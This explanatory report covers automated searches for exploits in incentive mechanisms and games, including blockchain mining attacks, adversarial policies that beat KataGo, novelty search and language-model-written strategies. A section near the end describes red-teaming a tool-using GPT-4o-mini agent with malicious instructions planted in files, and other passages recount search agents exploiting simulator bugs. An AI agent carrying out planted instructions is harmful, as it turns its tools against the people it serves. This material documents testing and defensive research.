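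The "full game" in this guarantee is the game that the simulator defines. In the SchellingCoin vote from earlier, a search that begins with everyone voting honestly stops in the first round, because a lone liar earns nothing. The search has found an equilibrium, but it cannot find the P + epsilon attack because the simulator contains no bribes.

The search has also missed the equilibrium in which everyone lies. It is guaranteed to find only one equilibrium, and when several exist, which one it finds can depend on the starting point. A tester can partly compensate by rerunning the search from dishonest populations.

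An equilibrium rules out only the gains a player could make by deviating alone. Two traders might still profit by acting together. To search for such joint strategies, the tester has to treat the pair as a single player who controls both accounts.

PSRO's guarantee is weaker because training may fail to find a profitable deviation that exists. It still converges in finite games if every search for such a deviation has some chance of success, but that may take far more rounds than is practical. Testers usually get what Bighashdel and colleagues call a resource-bounded result, which they interpret as "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE" (a Nash equilibrium). The measured gain can therefore be too low even if the simulator includes every move, because the search may overlook a good combination of moves. More computing power helps with this problem, but not with moves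 missing from the simulator.

### Choosing the opponents to train against

Each new strategy is a reply to a mixture, so the choice of mixture affects which strategies the search finds. In the game above, suppose the tester uses fictitious play, an older method that gives equal weight to every reply so far. After the first round, the opponent plays A and C half the time each. B now earns an average of $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.05$, but C earns $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, so the search picks C again and finds nothing new. This raises C's weight to two-thirds, and B becomes the best reply.

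A wasted round takes little time in this example, but in a large simulation each round can require training a neural network for days. Researchers therefore want to cover the important strategies in as few rounds as possible. They call this the strategy exploration problem.

The double oracle method trains each new strategy against the small game's equilibrium. This is often a poor target, though a natural one, because early on the small game may look nothing like the full one, and the resulting strategy may be useless against anything else. Bighashdel and colleagues describe many remedies, most of which train the new strategy against a broader mix of opponents. One keeps a minimum probability on every strategy in the population, so that training includes opponents that the equilibrium would drop.

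Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that no such remedy works well in every game. For any rule that picks the mixture using only the payoffs among strategies already found, and for any number $N$, there is a game with $N$ strategies in which the search either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding all $N$. A different rule could solve some of these games in a few rounds, but it would need payoffs that the search has not yet seen.

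This is a worst case, from games built to be difficult. It still matters for exploit hunting, because a designer cannot tell from the small game alone whether the search will find the important strategy next or last.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Global PSRO, judges each possible addition by what it does for the population as a whole. Their yardstick is population exploitability:

$$\mathrm{PE}(\text{population}) = \min_{\sigma}\; \text{exploitability}(\sigma)$$

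The exploitability of a mixture $\sigma$ is the most a player can gain by deviating from it to any strategy in the full game, averaged over the two players. A population's score is the lowest exploitability of any mixture its members can form. The score is zero if some mixture leaves neither player a profitable deviation.

In each round, Global PSRO trains replies to several mixtures at once, one chosen by a standard rule and the others at random. It provisionally adds each reply to the population and trains an attacker against the enlarged population to estimate how exploitable that population is. It then keeps the reply with the lowest estimate, along with the corresponding attacker.

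The researchers tested the method on card and dice games. In a 13-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game, Global PSRO reached an estimated exploitability of 0.046, compared with 0.193 for PSRO that replies to the small game's equilibrium and 0.132 for the best competing method. Each method had a budget of about 154 million simulated steps. But another method was ahead early in the Goofspiel runs, and the standard version did slightly better in Kuhn poker, a tiny game.

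These results apply to two-player games in which one player wins what the other loses, but most incentive mechanisms don't work that way. Voters in SchellingCoin can all be paid at once, and a decision market has many traders who may gain or lose together. Zhang and colleagues leave such games for future work because population exploitability is much harder to compute there.

Testers can also misjudge how exploitable a strategy is. When they can't compute an exact best response, they often pool the strategies from several searches and check whether any of them profits against the strategy being tested. This check misses any exploit that none of the searches found. Wang, Ma and Wellman tried it in a poker game small enough to compute the true exploitability. Some mixtures that looked safe against the pool were highly exploitable in the full game, and the check ranked fictitious play above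 a method that was actually better.

### Attacking blockchain rewards with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has found exploits in real incentive mechanisms. *SquirRL* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) used it to attack the rules by which blockchains reward the people who run them. In Bitcoin, miners use computing power to compete to add blocks to the ledger, and they earn a reward for each of their blocks that ends up on the accepted chain. A miner with 30 percent of the computing power should therefore earn about 30 percent of the rewards.

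To use SquirRL, a designer builds a simulation of the protocol, lists the moves, decides how many participants may behave strategically and picks a learning algorithm. With one strategic participant, SquirRL trains a best response to honest behavior. This is one round of the loop above and the most direct test of whether a participant can gain by deviating from honest behavior.

The researchers first tested SquirRL on selfish mining, a known attack in which a miner keeps new blocks secret and publishes them when that will waste the most work by other miners. The simulated miner could keep waiting, give up its secret chain, publish enough blocks to tie with the public chain, or publish enough to overtake it.

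Earlier theorists had computed the best possible strategy for this game, and SquirRL's rewards came within 1 percent of that strategy's. SquirRL also reverted to honest mining when the attacker had less than 25 percent of the computing power. In theory, selfish mining is unprofitable below that threshold if half of the honest miners side with the attacker in a tie. In another known attack, in which groups of miners sabotage each other from within, SquirRL's strategies and rewards came within 0.01 of the known equilibrium.

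The older methods store a table with an entry for every combination of state, move and next state. With 10,000 states and four moves, the table has 400 million entries. These methods also assume that the other participants never change their behavior. A neural network does not need the table, so Hou and colleagues could study attackers whose share of the computing power varied, and several attackers learning at once.

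The model had a flaw when it included several attackers. The researchers had followed the usual practice of letting attackers move after seeing what honest miners do, which is supposed to represent the worst case. But because a strategic miner always had to act later, it sometimes earned less than an honest one even when it copied the honest strategy. Any real miner can mine honestly, so the researchers changed the timing to let attackers imitate honest miners exactly and still have time to react to them.

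Other testers can also check whether a simulated attacker can earn at least the honest payoff by behaving honestly. If it can't, something is wrong with its list of moves.

In the corrected model, the strategy that is optimal for a lone selfish miner was no longer an equilibrium when two miners used it. With three strategic miners, none did better than by mining honestly, even though Hou and colleagues had added a temporary bonus for holding back blocks to encourage selfish mining. They say this suggests, but does not prove, that selfish mining is unprofitable when at least three miners try it.

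SquirRL also found a new attack. Ethereum was planning to add a voting system called Casper FFG, in which participants put down deposits and vote on checkpoints in the ledger. Those who vote for the losing checkpoint forfeit part of their deposit. Other researchers had shown that honest voting was an equilibrium of this system on its own. Hou and colleagues simulated a simplified version together with mining, and gave one attacker both computing power and votes.

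The attacker learned to mine two checkpoints in secret. When honest participants proposed a competing checkpoint, the attacker released its first one and waited until the honest checkpoint had almost a third of the votes, just short of the level that would stop the attacker's checkpoint from reaching the required two-thirds. It then published the second checkpoint, which made its chain the longer one. The remaining honest voters had to switch to that chain, and those who had already voted for the honest checkpoint lost money. The attacker's share of the voting rewards was up to 30 percent higher than if it had behaved honestly.

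Nobody had programmed this sequence, but every step in it was on the list. The search could find the attack only because the researchers had chosen to simulate mining and voting together.

A list of an attacker's possible moves can be complete only for a particular model. Theorists have proved that a lone selfish miner gains nothing from moves beyond the four that SquirRL used. But Hou and colleagues mention published attacks outside that proof's model, which bribe other miners and need no computing power. They state that SquirRL cannot prove a mechanism secure, and recommend it as a "quick-and-dirty" tool for cases where theory is infeasible.

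### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

SquirRL might miss an attack simply because its training was too short or too crude. The board game Go is a good test of whether enough training solves this problem, since its moves are fixed and programs play it far better than people do.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by self-play, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor. The researchers trained an adversary to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When looking ahead, it could query KataGo's neural network to predict replies, but it could not see the network's weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of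 KataGo, then against stronger ones.

The first successful adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without lookahead. The researchers then added a rule that prevented such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

The researchers trained another adversary against the patched version. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, and KataGo did not detect that the ring was in danger until it was too late to save. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99 percent. More lookahead made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. Lookahead is measured in "visits", the number of positions the program explores before each move. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans,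 the adversary beat the unpatched version in 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, it still won 72 percent of 50 games.

The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it easily. Training it took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned its strategy from its games and used it to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

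People had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Self-play had not exposed it either, although each version of KataGo trained by trying to beat itself. A designer who tests a market with very skilled simulated traders faces the same problem. Skill against ordinary opponents does not show that the traders have explored unusual strategies, and a much weaker player may beat them.

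The adversary exploited a flaw in a trained player, not in the rules of Go, so the result applies most directly to incentive mechanisms that rely on trained programs, for example as judges or market makers. For other mechanisms, it is evidence of how much a powerful search can overlook.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version of KataGo, and it soon won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

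Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses more thoroughly and found that new adversaries beat all of them. The first was the developers' continuing training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds in which the researchers alternately trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary and trained the adversary to beat the result. The third was a new program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the original design.

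| Defense | New attack | Adversary's win rate | Visits per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | Gift of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, by the last adversary in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
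| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

The defenses made attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, the adversary that won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version won 27 percent when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The win rate of the separately trained adversary in the fifth row fell from 81 percent to 4 percent when the defender went from 512 to 4,096 visits. But that adversary had used less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power. The last adversary in the series still won often against the same defender at 65,536 visits.

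In the arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders against known attacks. A mechanism designer would face a similar imbalance. A rule change may quickly stop a known exploit, but the changed mechanism needs a new search, because rerunning the old attack shows very little about whether other exploits exist. Both research groups suggest that population methods such as PSRO might produce more robust players than self-play does, but neither tested this on KataGo.

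Most of the new attacks were also variations on the old one. Every adversary in the arms race used a ring, and each began training where the previous one had stopped. To get something different, Tseng and colleagues went back to an early adversary that had not yet learned the ring trick. When they trained it against the December 2023 version, it found the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. When they trained the same early adversary against the winner of the arms race, it found a ring again.

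An adversary rewarded only for winning gets no reward for abandoning a strategy that still works. One way to find others is to restart the search from different points. Another is to keep an archive of solutions that differ from each other, as the search method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) does.

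## What does rewarding novelty add to the search for exploits?

A search that rewards only profit tends to return variations on what already works. Most of the Go adversaries, for example, used rings. It can also find nothing if every step toward an exploit loses money. Rewarding novelty, or favoring strategies unlike those already found, can help with both problems, but the search is still limited to the moves in the simulator.

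### Why following profit can lead nowhere

Consider again the vote with 101 voters and a $10 reward, where an attacker can pay $100 for contracts that will be worth $10,000 if the false answer wins. The attacker can also buy false votes outright for $11 each, a dollar more than the reward the voters expect to lose. With the contracts and $k$ paid voters, the attacker's profit is

$$\text{profit}(k) = \begin{cases} -100 - 11k & \text{if } k \le 50 \\ 10{,}000 - 100 - 11k & \text{if } k \ge 51 \end{cases}$$

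Paying 51 voters earns $9,339, but paying 50 loses $650. A search that starts from doing nothing, makes one small change at a time and keeps only changes that raise profit never leaves its starting point, because buying the contracts loses $100 and paying one voter loses $11. PSRO gets stuck in the same way if its inner training relies on small improvements.

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call problems like this deceptive, because progress toward the goal looks like failure. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get out, you first have to push your fingers further in.

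Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards each strategy for behaving differently from the others. The experimenter describes behavior with numbers, called features, and the search measures how far a strategy is from its nearest neighbors. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) gives the usual score, the average distance to the $m$ nearest:

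$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $x$ is the new strategy's behavior and $\mu_i$ is its $i$-th nearest neighbor. Suppose the only feature is the number of paid voters, and the three nearest strategies pay 38, 39 and 40 voters. A strategy that pays 51 voters then scores $(13 + 12 + 11)/3 = 12$, however much money it loses. The search can also keep an archive of past behaviors to avoid repeating them.

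Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in a deceptive maze and on simulated two-legged walkers. It got robots through the maze in significantly fewer trials than a search that rewarded progress toward the goal, and its walkers went significantly further.

But ignoring the goal can waste a lot of time. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes robots that depended on a charging station. When the experimenters measured novelty by features that had little to do with survival, such as average movement, the search was free to explore new ways of moving that left every robot out of power. A similar search in a market could spend most of its time on new strategies that lose money.

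### Keeping the best strategy of each kind

Quality-diversity search combines the two aims by keeping the best solution of each different kind. A simple version is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe. Applied to exploits, it works like this:

1. Choose a few features and divide each into ranges. Every combination of ranges is a cell in the archive.
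2. Generate some random strategies, simulate them, and put each in the cell that matches its features.
3. Pick a strategy from the archive at random, copy it and make a random change to the copy. This is a mutation.
4. Simulate the new strategy. If its cell is empty, or if it earns more than the strategy already there, put it in the cell. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until time runs out.

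For the vote, suppose that the features are the channel used and the number of accomplices. Let the attacker also be able to threaten voters, at an invented cost of $20 each, and count anyone the attacker pays or threatens as an accomplice. A mutation can add or remove up to ten accomplices, or buy or sell the contracts. After a long enough search, the archive looks like this:

| Accomplices | Trading only | Side payments | Threats |
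|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | – | – |
| 1–10 | – | −$11 | −$20 |
| 11–20 | – | −$121 | −$220 |
| 21–30 | – | −$231 | −$420 |
| 31–40 | – | −$341 | −$620 |
| 41–50 | – | −$451 | −$820 |
| 51–60 | – | $9,339 | $8,880 |

The search reaches the last row by keeping strategies that lose money. The best strategy with 1 to 10 paid voters pays just one and buys no contracts. Adding ten voters loses more money but fills an empty cell, so the search keeps the result. It can then go from 11 voters to 21, and eventually to 51. The 51-voter strategy at first has no contracts and loses $561, but a later mutation buys them and turns the loss into a profit of $9,339.

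The archive also keeps the threats. A search for the highest profit would return only the bribes, so a designer who found a way to stop bribery might think the vote was safe.

Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with three other methods on small neural networks that had to recognize patterns. One of the three was an ordinary evolutionary search, which looked only for the best solution. Over 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites filled more cells than the others and found better single solutions than the ordinary search. The ancestors of its final solutions were often spread across many regions of the archive. They call the experiments preliminary in their draft, but the results support the idea that mediocre solutions of one kind can lead to good solutions of another.

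### An exploit without a cell of its own

If the simulated attacker can also make conditional promises, it can offer the P + epsilon deal to 60 voters, who all vote falsely, and end up owing them nothing, for a profit of $9,900. This strategy uses side payments and has 51 to 60 accomplices, so it belongs in the same cell as the outright bribe and replaces it in the archive. A designer who then blocks promises that depend on the result of the vote would have to run the search again to learn that outright bribes still work.

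If the attacker had to spend $1,000 to set up the promise, it would earn $8,900, less than the outright bribe, and the search would discard it. The search keeps only the strategy that earns more, because the features do not include whether a payment is conditional.

A different choice of features could have made the attack easy to spot. If the designer had recorded how much the attacker pays out in bribes, one cell would have been for successful bribery in which the attacker pays nothing. That sounds impossible, but P + epsilon would fill the cell. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' stories, describes a similar case with a six-legged robot. The features were the shares of time that each foot touched the ground. The researchers assumed that no robot could walk with all six at zero, but MAP-Elites found one that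 flipped over and walked on its elbows.

An empty cell is harder to interpret. Mouret and Clune point out that there may be no solution of that kind, or the search may have failed to find it. In a market, the simulator might also lack the necessary move. A column for tampering with a thermometer would stay empty if no simulated trader could reach the thermometer. Mouret and Clune measure coverage as the share of fillable cells that a run fills. That share can be 100 percent even if the search has missed most of the exploits that matter.

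Each added feature multiplies the number of cells, so a search can't include every feature anyone can think of. Ten features with five ranges each make almost 10 million cells. Features also differ in how much they help find good solutions. *Quality Diversity* (2016) calls a feature aligned if seeking variety in it also tends to improve performance. In a maze, for example, a robot that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the exit. In the vote, the number of accomplices is aligned in the same way, at least up to 51. The study found that badly aligned features can prevent a search from finding the best solutions in hard mazes, and that using several sets of features at once helps. Somebody still has to choose the sets, and *Agent Spaces* (2021) argues that the variety novelty search achieves depends on the beliefs of whoever defines behavior.

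The effect of rewarding novelty depends on what counts as new. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at the AI company OpenAI studied agents that could move boxes and ramps in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. One experiment rewarded the agents for reaching situations they had rarely been in before. The agents moved the boxes a lot when only the boxes' positions counted, but much less when everything they could observe counted, since almost any change then made a situation new. Baker and colleagues concluded that in complex environments, people have to pick out the interesting features by hand.

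### Flaws in the simulator and flaws in the mechanism

The hide-and-seek agents are better known for the strategies they learned without any reward for novelty. In the main experiment, hiders earned points for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb into the shelters, and the hiders soon responded by locking the ramps in place at the edge of the play area.

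The researchers thought this would be the last stage. But after 380 million games, the seekers began bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto it and riding it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground, and any box they held moved with them. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes first. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies.

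Real people cannot ride a box by pushing on themselves, so the seekers had found a flaw in the simulator. It would be a flaw in the game itself only if the game took place in the simulator, as a video game does. The same distinction applies to markets. If a simulated attacker wins by promising millions of dollars it does not have, but real voters would insist on seeing the money in escrow, the designer should correct the simulator and leave the voting rules alone.

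Lehman and colleagues collected many examples of both kinds of flaw. In 1997, a search for software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier quickly produced almost perfect scores. It used forces that would have badly damaged a real aircraft but exceeded the biggest number the simulator could store, which sometimes made the computed force zero. In another project, physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists corrected their model, but the search found another impossible arrangement, and they ended the collaboration.

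Other searches found flaws in the program that people wanted to beat. One played the Atari game Q\*bert and found a sequence of moves that made the platforms blink and the score climb to nearly a million, compared with a previous record of about 24,000. The game's original developers had not known about the bug. In a student contest of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, one program learned to play its first move extremely far away. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to expand their stored boards to include the move, and forfeited.

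These searches ran against the real software, so the exploits they found already worked on it. A designer can get some of this benefit by running a market's actual code inside the simulation, so that any flaws found in the code are real. The behavior of voters and traders will still be modeled, so the designer needs evidence from outside the simulator to check an exploit that depends on how people react, for example by offering a small version of the deal to real participants.

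Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often searches find such flaws. Most of the searches also rewarded performance rather than novelty. The stories are good evidence that a search can use a simulator in ways its designers overlooked, but weak evidence that rewarding novelty makes this more likely.

### Mapping the weaknesses of a football team

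The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* gives more direct evidence for the value of an archive. It describes MADRID, a method that *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) used to look for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that plays simulated 11-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days and was the strongest program for this game.

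MADRID searches for positions in which TiZero plays badly, rather than training a new opponent as the Go researchers did. Each position gives the locations of the ball and the 20 outfield players, and a mutation moves them slightly. The features are the ball's location, in one of 160 zones of the field, and the comparison team. The 51 comparison teams were 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple programs that came with the game, so there are 8,160 cells.

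To score a position, MADRID lets a comparison team play TiZero from there, then lets TiZero play the same side against itself:

$$\text{estimated regret} = V(\text{comparison}, \text{TiZero}) - V(\text{TiZero}, \text{TiZero})$$

Here $V$ is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if the second team scores and 0 if nobody does within a short time limit. This is the gain formula from the stress test, with the comparison team as the deviation. The best possible team might do better than the comparison team, so the true regret could be higher. But MADRID averages only four games per position and keeps the highest results, so luck probably inflates some of the estimates.

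In about 90 percent of the positions in the archive, a team that was weaker overall did better than TiZero. In the worst cases, Samvelyan and colleagues saw TiZero pass to players who were clearly offside, shoot from narrow angles when better ones were available, and fail to stop opponents who ran slowly with the ball. Sometimes it shot into its own goal for no apparent reason.

Comparing MADRID with two simpler searches shows which parts of the method mattered. On completely random positions, TiZero was slightly better than the comparison teams, so random testing would have made it look sound. The second search kept an archive but filled it with new random positions instead of mutating old ones. It did about as well as MADRID at first but then fell behind, so mutating positions that were already bad for TiZero helped to find worse ones.

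None of the features described offside passes or own goals. The search found these mistakes because it had to find bad positions all over the field, and people recognized them when they watched the games. An archive can therefore reveal features nobody listed, but only if an exploit with such a feature is the best in some cell and somebody notices what is different about it. Market designers should read the strategies in an archive as well as their profits.

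### Testing a language-model agent with tools

In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) applied a related idea to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They gave it tools for handling files, email and web pages and for running computer commands, and planted malicious instructions in some of the files. An attack succeeded if the model read one of these instructions and carried it out.

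Their search method was Go-Explore, which keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to one of them and tries something new from there. The description of a situation determines what counts as new. The simplest description listed only the names of the tools the model had used. Because the model refused most requests, very different attempts looked the same under this description, so they also tried adding details such as recent messages and the tools' outputs. They also tried giving bonus points for signs of a successful attack and using prompts aimed at particular tools.

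The table shows their main results. An alert is anything the automatic detector flagged, and a verified attack is one with a traceable chain from the malicious instruction to the harmful action.

| Version of the search | Run | Alerts | Verified attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names only | 150 seconds, with a filter for suspicious text | 10 | 6 |
| Tool names only | 90 seconds | 2 | 0 |
| Detailed description | 90 seconds | 16 | 0 |
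| Detailed description and bonus points | 90 seconds | 1 | 0 |
| Bonus points only | 90 seconds | 18 | 0 |
| Targeted prompts only | 90 seconds | 13 | 1 |
| All three changes | 90 seconds | 0 | 0 |

Bhatt and colleagues conclude that simple descriptions work best and that bonus points do harm. The bonus points did produce many false alarms, plausibly because they rewarded a detector's alerts. The evidence for simple descriptions is much weaker. All six attacks came from one run that was longer than the others and had a filter, and the 90-second run with the same description found none.

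Chance also made a large difference. The researchers repeated the comparison of descriptions with five random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. The detailed description averaged 4.6 alerts and the simple one 1.8, the opposite of what the verified attacks suggest. But one seed produced 16 of the detailed description's 23 alerts, and without that seed both descriptions average 1.75. The comparison involved 28 short runs on a single model, and none searched without an archive, so the study cannot show how much the archive helped.

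Finding more attacks also did not always mean finding more types of attack. One agent with the added features found five attacks in 180 seconds, all of which made the model write something it should not have. Three simpler agents with different settings, running for 60 seconds each, found only two attacks, but of different types. In a larger test without the filter, 20 agents found four types of attack, and 100 agents found 54 attacks, all of the same four types. There may have been little else to find, or the agents may all have been searching in similar places. The detector could also flag only the kinds of behavior that its designers had described, so it would not have counted an attack of any other kind.

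## What changes when language models write the strategies?

Most of the searches described so far improve a strategy a little at a time, which in reinforcement learning can take millions of games. A language model can instead read the rules and the opponents' strategies, then write a complete new strategy as a computer program. In the vote with 101 voters, it could go straight from doing nothing to bribing 51 people, without trying the losing strategies in between. The program is also much easier for people to read than a neural network.

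### Writing a reply to a mixture of opponents

PSRO usually uses reinforcement learning to find its reply to a mixture of opponents. *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies in Games* (Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model instead, in a method called LLM-PSRO. The method turns the mixture into a single program that picks one of the existing programs at random before each game. The language model receives this program's full code and a request to beat it. It writes several candidates, and the one that does best over 1,000 games joins the population.

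The researchers tested this on checkers with CodeLlama-7b, a small model for writing code. Each of the 20 runs began with three programs written without any information about opponents and added five more. By the end, the original three had only about a quarter of the weight in the equilibrium, although they made up three-eighths of the population. This suggests the new programs were probably stronger, but Bachrach and colleagues compared the programs only with each other.

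*Code-Space Response Oracles*, from Google DeepMind, extends the method and tests it against outside opponents. The method, CSRO for short, starts with one simple program and keeps PSRO's loop. In each round, it produces the new strategy in three steps:

1. Give the language model the rules, the format that a program must follow, and the opponents' code or a summary of it in words.
2. Have the model write a reply, and measure how well the reply does against the mixture.
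3. Improve the reply if necessary and add it to the population.

The three variants of CSRO differ in step 3. **ZeroShot** adds the model's first reply without trying to improve it. **LinearRefinement** sends a losing program back to the model with its score and asks for a better one, up to ten times, stopping once the program at least breaks even. **AlphaEvolve**, a system Google DeepMind had already used for problems in mathematics, develops several groups of programs in parallel. The language model keeps modifying programs from each group, and the search favors the versions that score best. The researchers ran each variant for 20 rounds with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025.

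### Forty-three rock-paper-scissors bots

The main test was rock-paper-scissors, played for 1,000 rounds against the same opponent. The winner of each round gains a point and the loser loses one. A player who chooses at random breaks even on average against any opponent. To do better, a player has to predict the opponent's moves while keeping its own moves hard to predict.

The researchers used 43 hand-written bots from programming competitions held around 2000 as opponents. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) had turned these bots into a standard test in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. One bot always plays rock, while the best ones try many ways of predicting the opponent and use whichever has worked.

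The test measures a strategy's average winnings and how badly it loses to its worst opponent:

$$\text{within-population exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{b \in B}\; u(b, \pi)$$

Here $B$ is the set of 43 bots and $u(b, \pi)$ is the number of points that bot $b$ wins from strategy $\pi$ in an average match. This measure differs from the similarly named population exploitability of Global PSRO, which allows any strategy in the game as the attacker.

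The table shows the results, with margins of error where the researchers gave them. The last five rows are from Lanctot and colleagues.

| Strategy | Average points won per match | Points lost to the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| CSRO, AlphaEvolve | 50.5 ± 1.9 | 25.2 ± 20.3 |
| CSRO, LinearRefinement with code of top five opponents | 159.8 ± 7.7 | 37.7 ± 10.6 |
| CSRO, ZeroShot with summaries | 130.2 ± 15.4 | 66.7 ± 25.9 |
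| PSRO with reinforcement learning | −108.9 ± 17.6 | 423.2 ± 28.0 |
| Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning | −0.5 | 8.6 |
| Contextual regret minimization, trained by self-play | 164.8 | 16.3 |
| A 70-billion-parameter language model choosing every move | 201.0 | 45.8 |
| Greenberg, the best hand-written bot | 288.2 | 3.7 |
| Random play | 0.0 | 9.3 |

All three CSRO variants did far better than PSRO with reinforcement learning, by much more than the margins of error, but that baseline was weak. Even with tuned settings, it lost an average of 109 points per match and would have done better by playing at random. Contextual regret minimization, which did not use a language model, beat every CSRO variant in the table on both measures.

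The AlphaEvolve variant has the lowest exploitability of the three, but its margin of ±20.3 is almost as large as the exploitability itself. *Code-Space Response Oracles* does not define the margin, and gives the number of runs as five in one place and three in another. The best run lost 3.3 points to the opponent that did best against it. If there were three runs, the other two averaged about 36, close to LinearRefinement's result. The data therefore do not show whether the AlphaEvolve variant or LinearRefinement is less exploitable.

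Small differences also mean little because random play scores 9.3, even though its true exploitability is zero. This is partly because the measure takes the highest of 43 noisy averages. Q-learning's results are almost the same as random play's, so its low exploitability is not much of an achievement.

The measure can also be far too low, because it covers only 43 attackers. Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learning programs against each bot. On average, a bot lost 316 points to its most damaging opponent in the original population, but 420 to the best of the trained attackers. A trained attacker might also win much more than 25 points from the AlphaEvolve strategy.

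Without any information about opponents, ZeroShot won 135 points on average but lost 614 to its worst opponent. The model could beat typical bots without this information, but it had to be shown strong opponents to avoid an obvious weakness. The form of the information also mattered, but not consistently. When LinearRefinement received code, showing it the five opponents with the most weight in the mixture, instead of every opponent above a minimum weight, cut exploitability from 183 to 38. With summaries, the same change raised exploitability from 137 to 185, although the margins of error were wide enough for this increase to be chance.

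The researchers also tested CSRO in 100-hand matches of a small version of poker. The AlphaEvolve variant lost an average of 4.4 chips per match to a near-equilibrium strategy, compared with 58.4 for PSRO with reinforcement learning. It also won 110 chips from a player who always called, while the equilibrium strategy won only 62. These results support the idea that strategies written as programs can adapt to a particular opponent, but the test had only three opponents, two of them trivial.

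### What readable strategies reveal

The rock-paper-scissors program with the highest average score won 238 points per match, which would have put it between second and third among the 43 bots. It combines 32 methods of predicting the opponent's next move and gives much more weight to those that have worked recently. One of these methods assumes that the opponent is predicting the program's moves in a similar way.

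A tester who found a winning strategy like this in a market could read its code to learn which rule it exploited. With the Go adversaries, people had to work this out by watching games.

A program's comments may not match its code. The opening comment of the best poker program describes an adjustable "bravery" parameter that responds to the opponent, but the published code contains no such parameter. The program instead adapts by counting how often the opponent folds, calls or raises. Testers therefore have to check comments, and any summary written by a language model, against what the code does.

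### Letting the model decide what is new

CSRO looks for strategies that win. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, also reward variety. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, and here it means a language model. The researchers' main method, Quality-Diversity Self-Play, keeps an archive of programs for each side of a game. Like MAP-Elites, it keeps the best strategy of each kind, but nobody has to choose the features that define the kinds. To add a program to one archive, the method takes these steps:

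1. Pick a program from each archive, play them against each other, and show the language model the result along with some similar programs.
2. Ask the model to write something new, and have it fix any bugs.
3. Convert the code into 64 numbers with an embedding model, which gives similar texts similar numbers, and use them to find the closest programs in the archive.
4. Ask the language model whether the new program really differs from these neighbors. If it does, add it.
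5. If it does not, test the new program and its closest neighbor against the other side, and keep the better one.

The archive in the previous section discarded a costly P + epsilon promise because an outright bribe in the same cell earned more. Quality-Diversity Self-Play could keep both if the language model classified a conditional promise as a different kind of strategy. The designer would not have to think of that distinction in advance.

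Dharna and colleagues compared this method with three others. The first only tries to improve the latest program on each side, and the second rewards only novelty. The third is an "open-loop" baseline, which shows the model an earlier program and asks for another without reporting how well any program performed. Its results indicate how much the model can do from its training alone.

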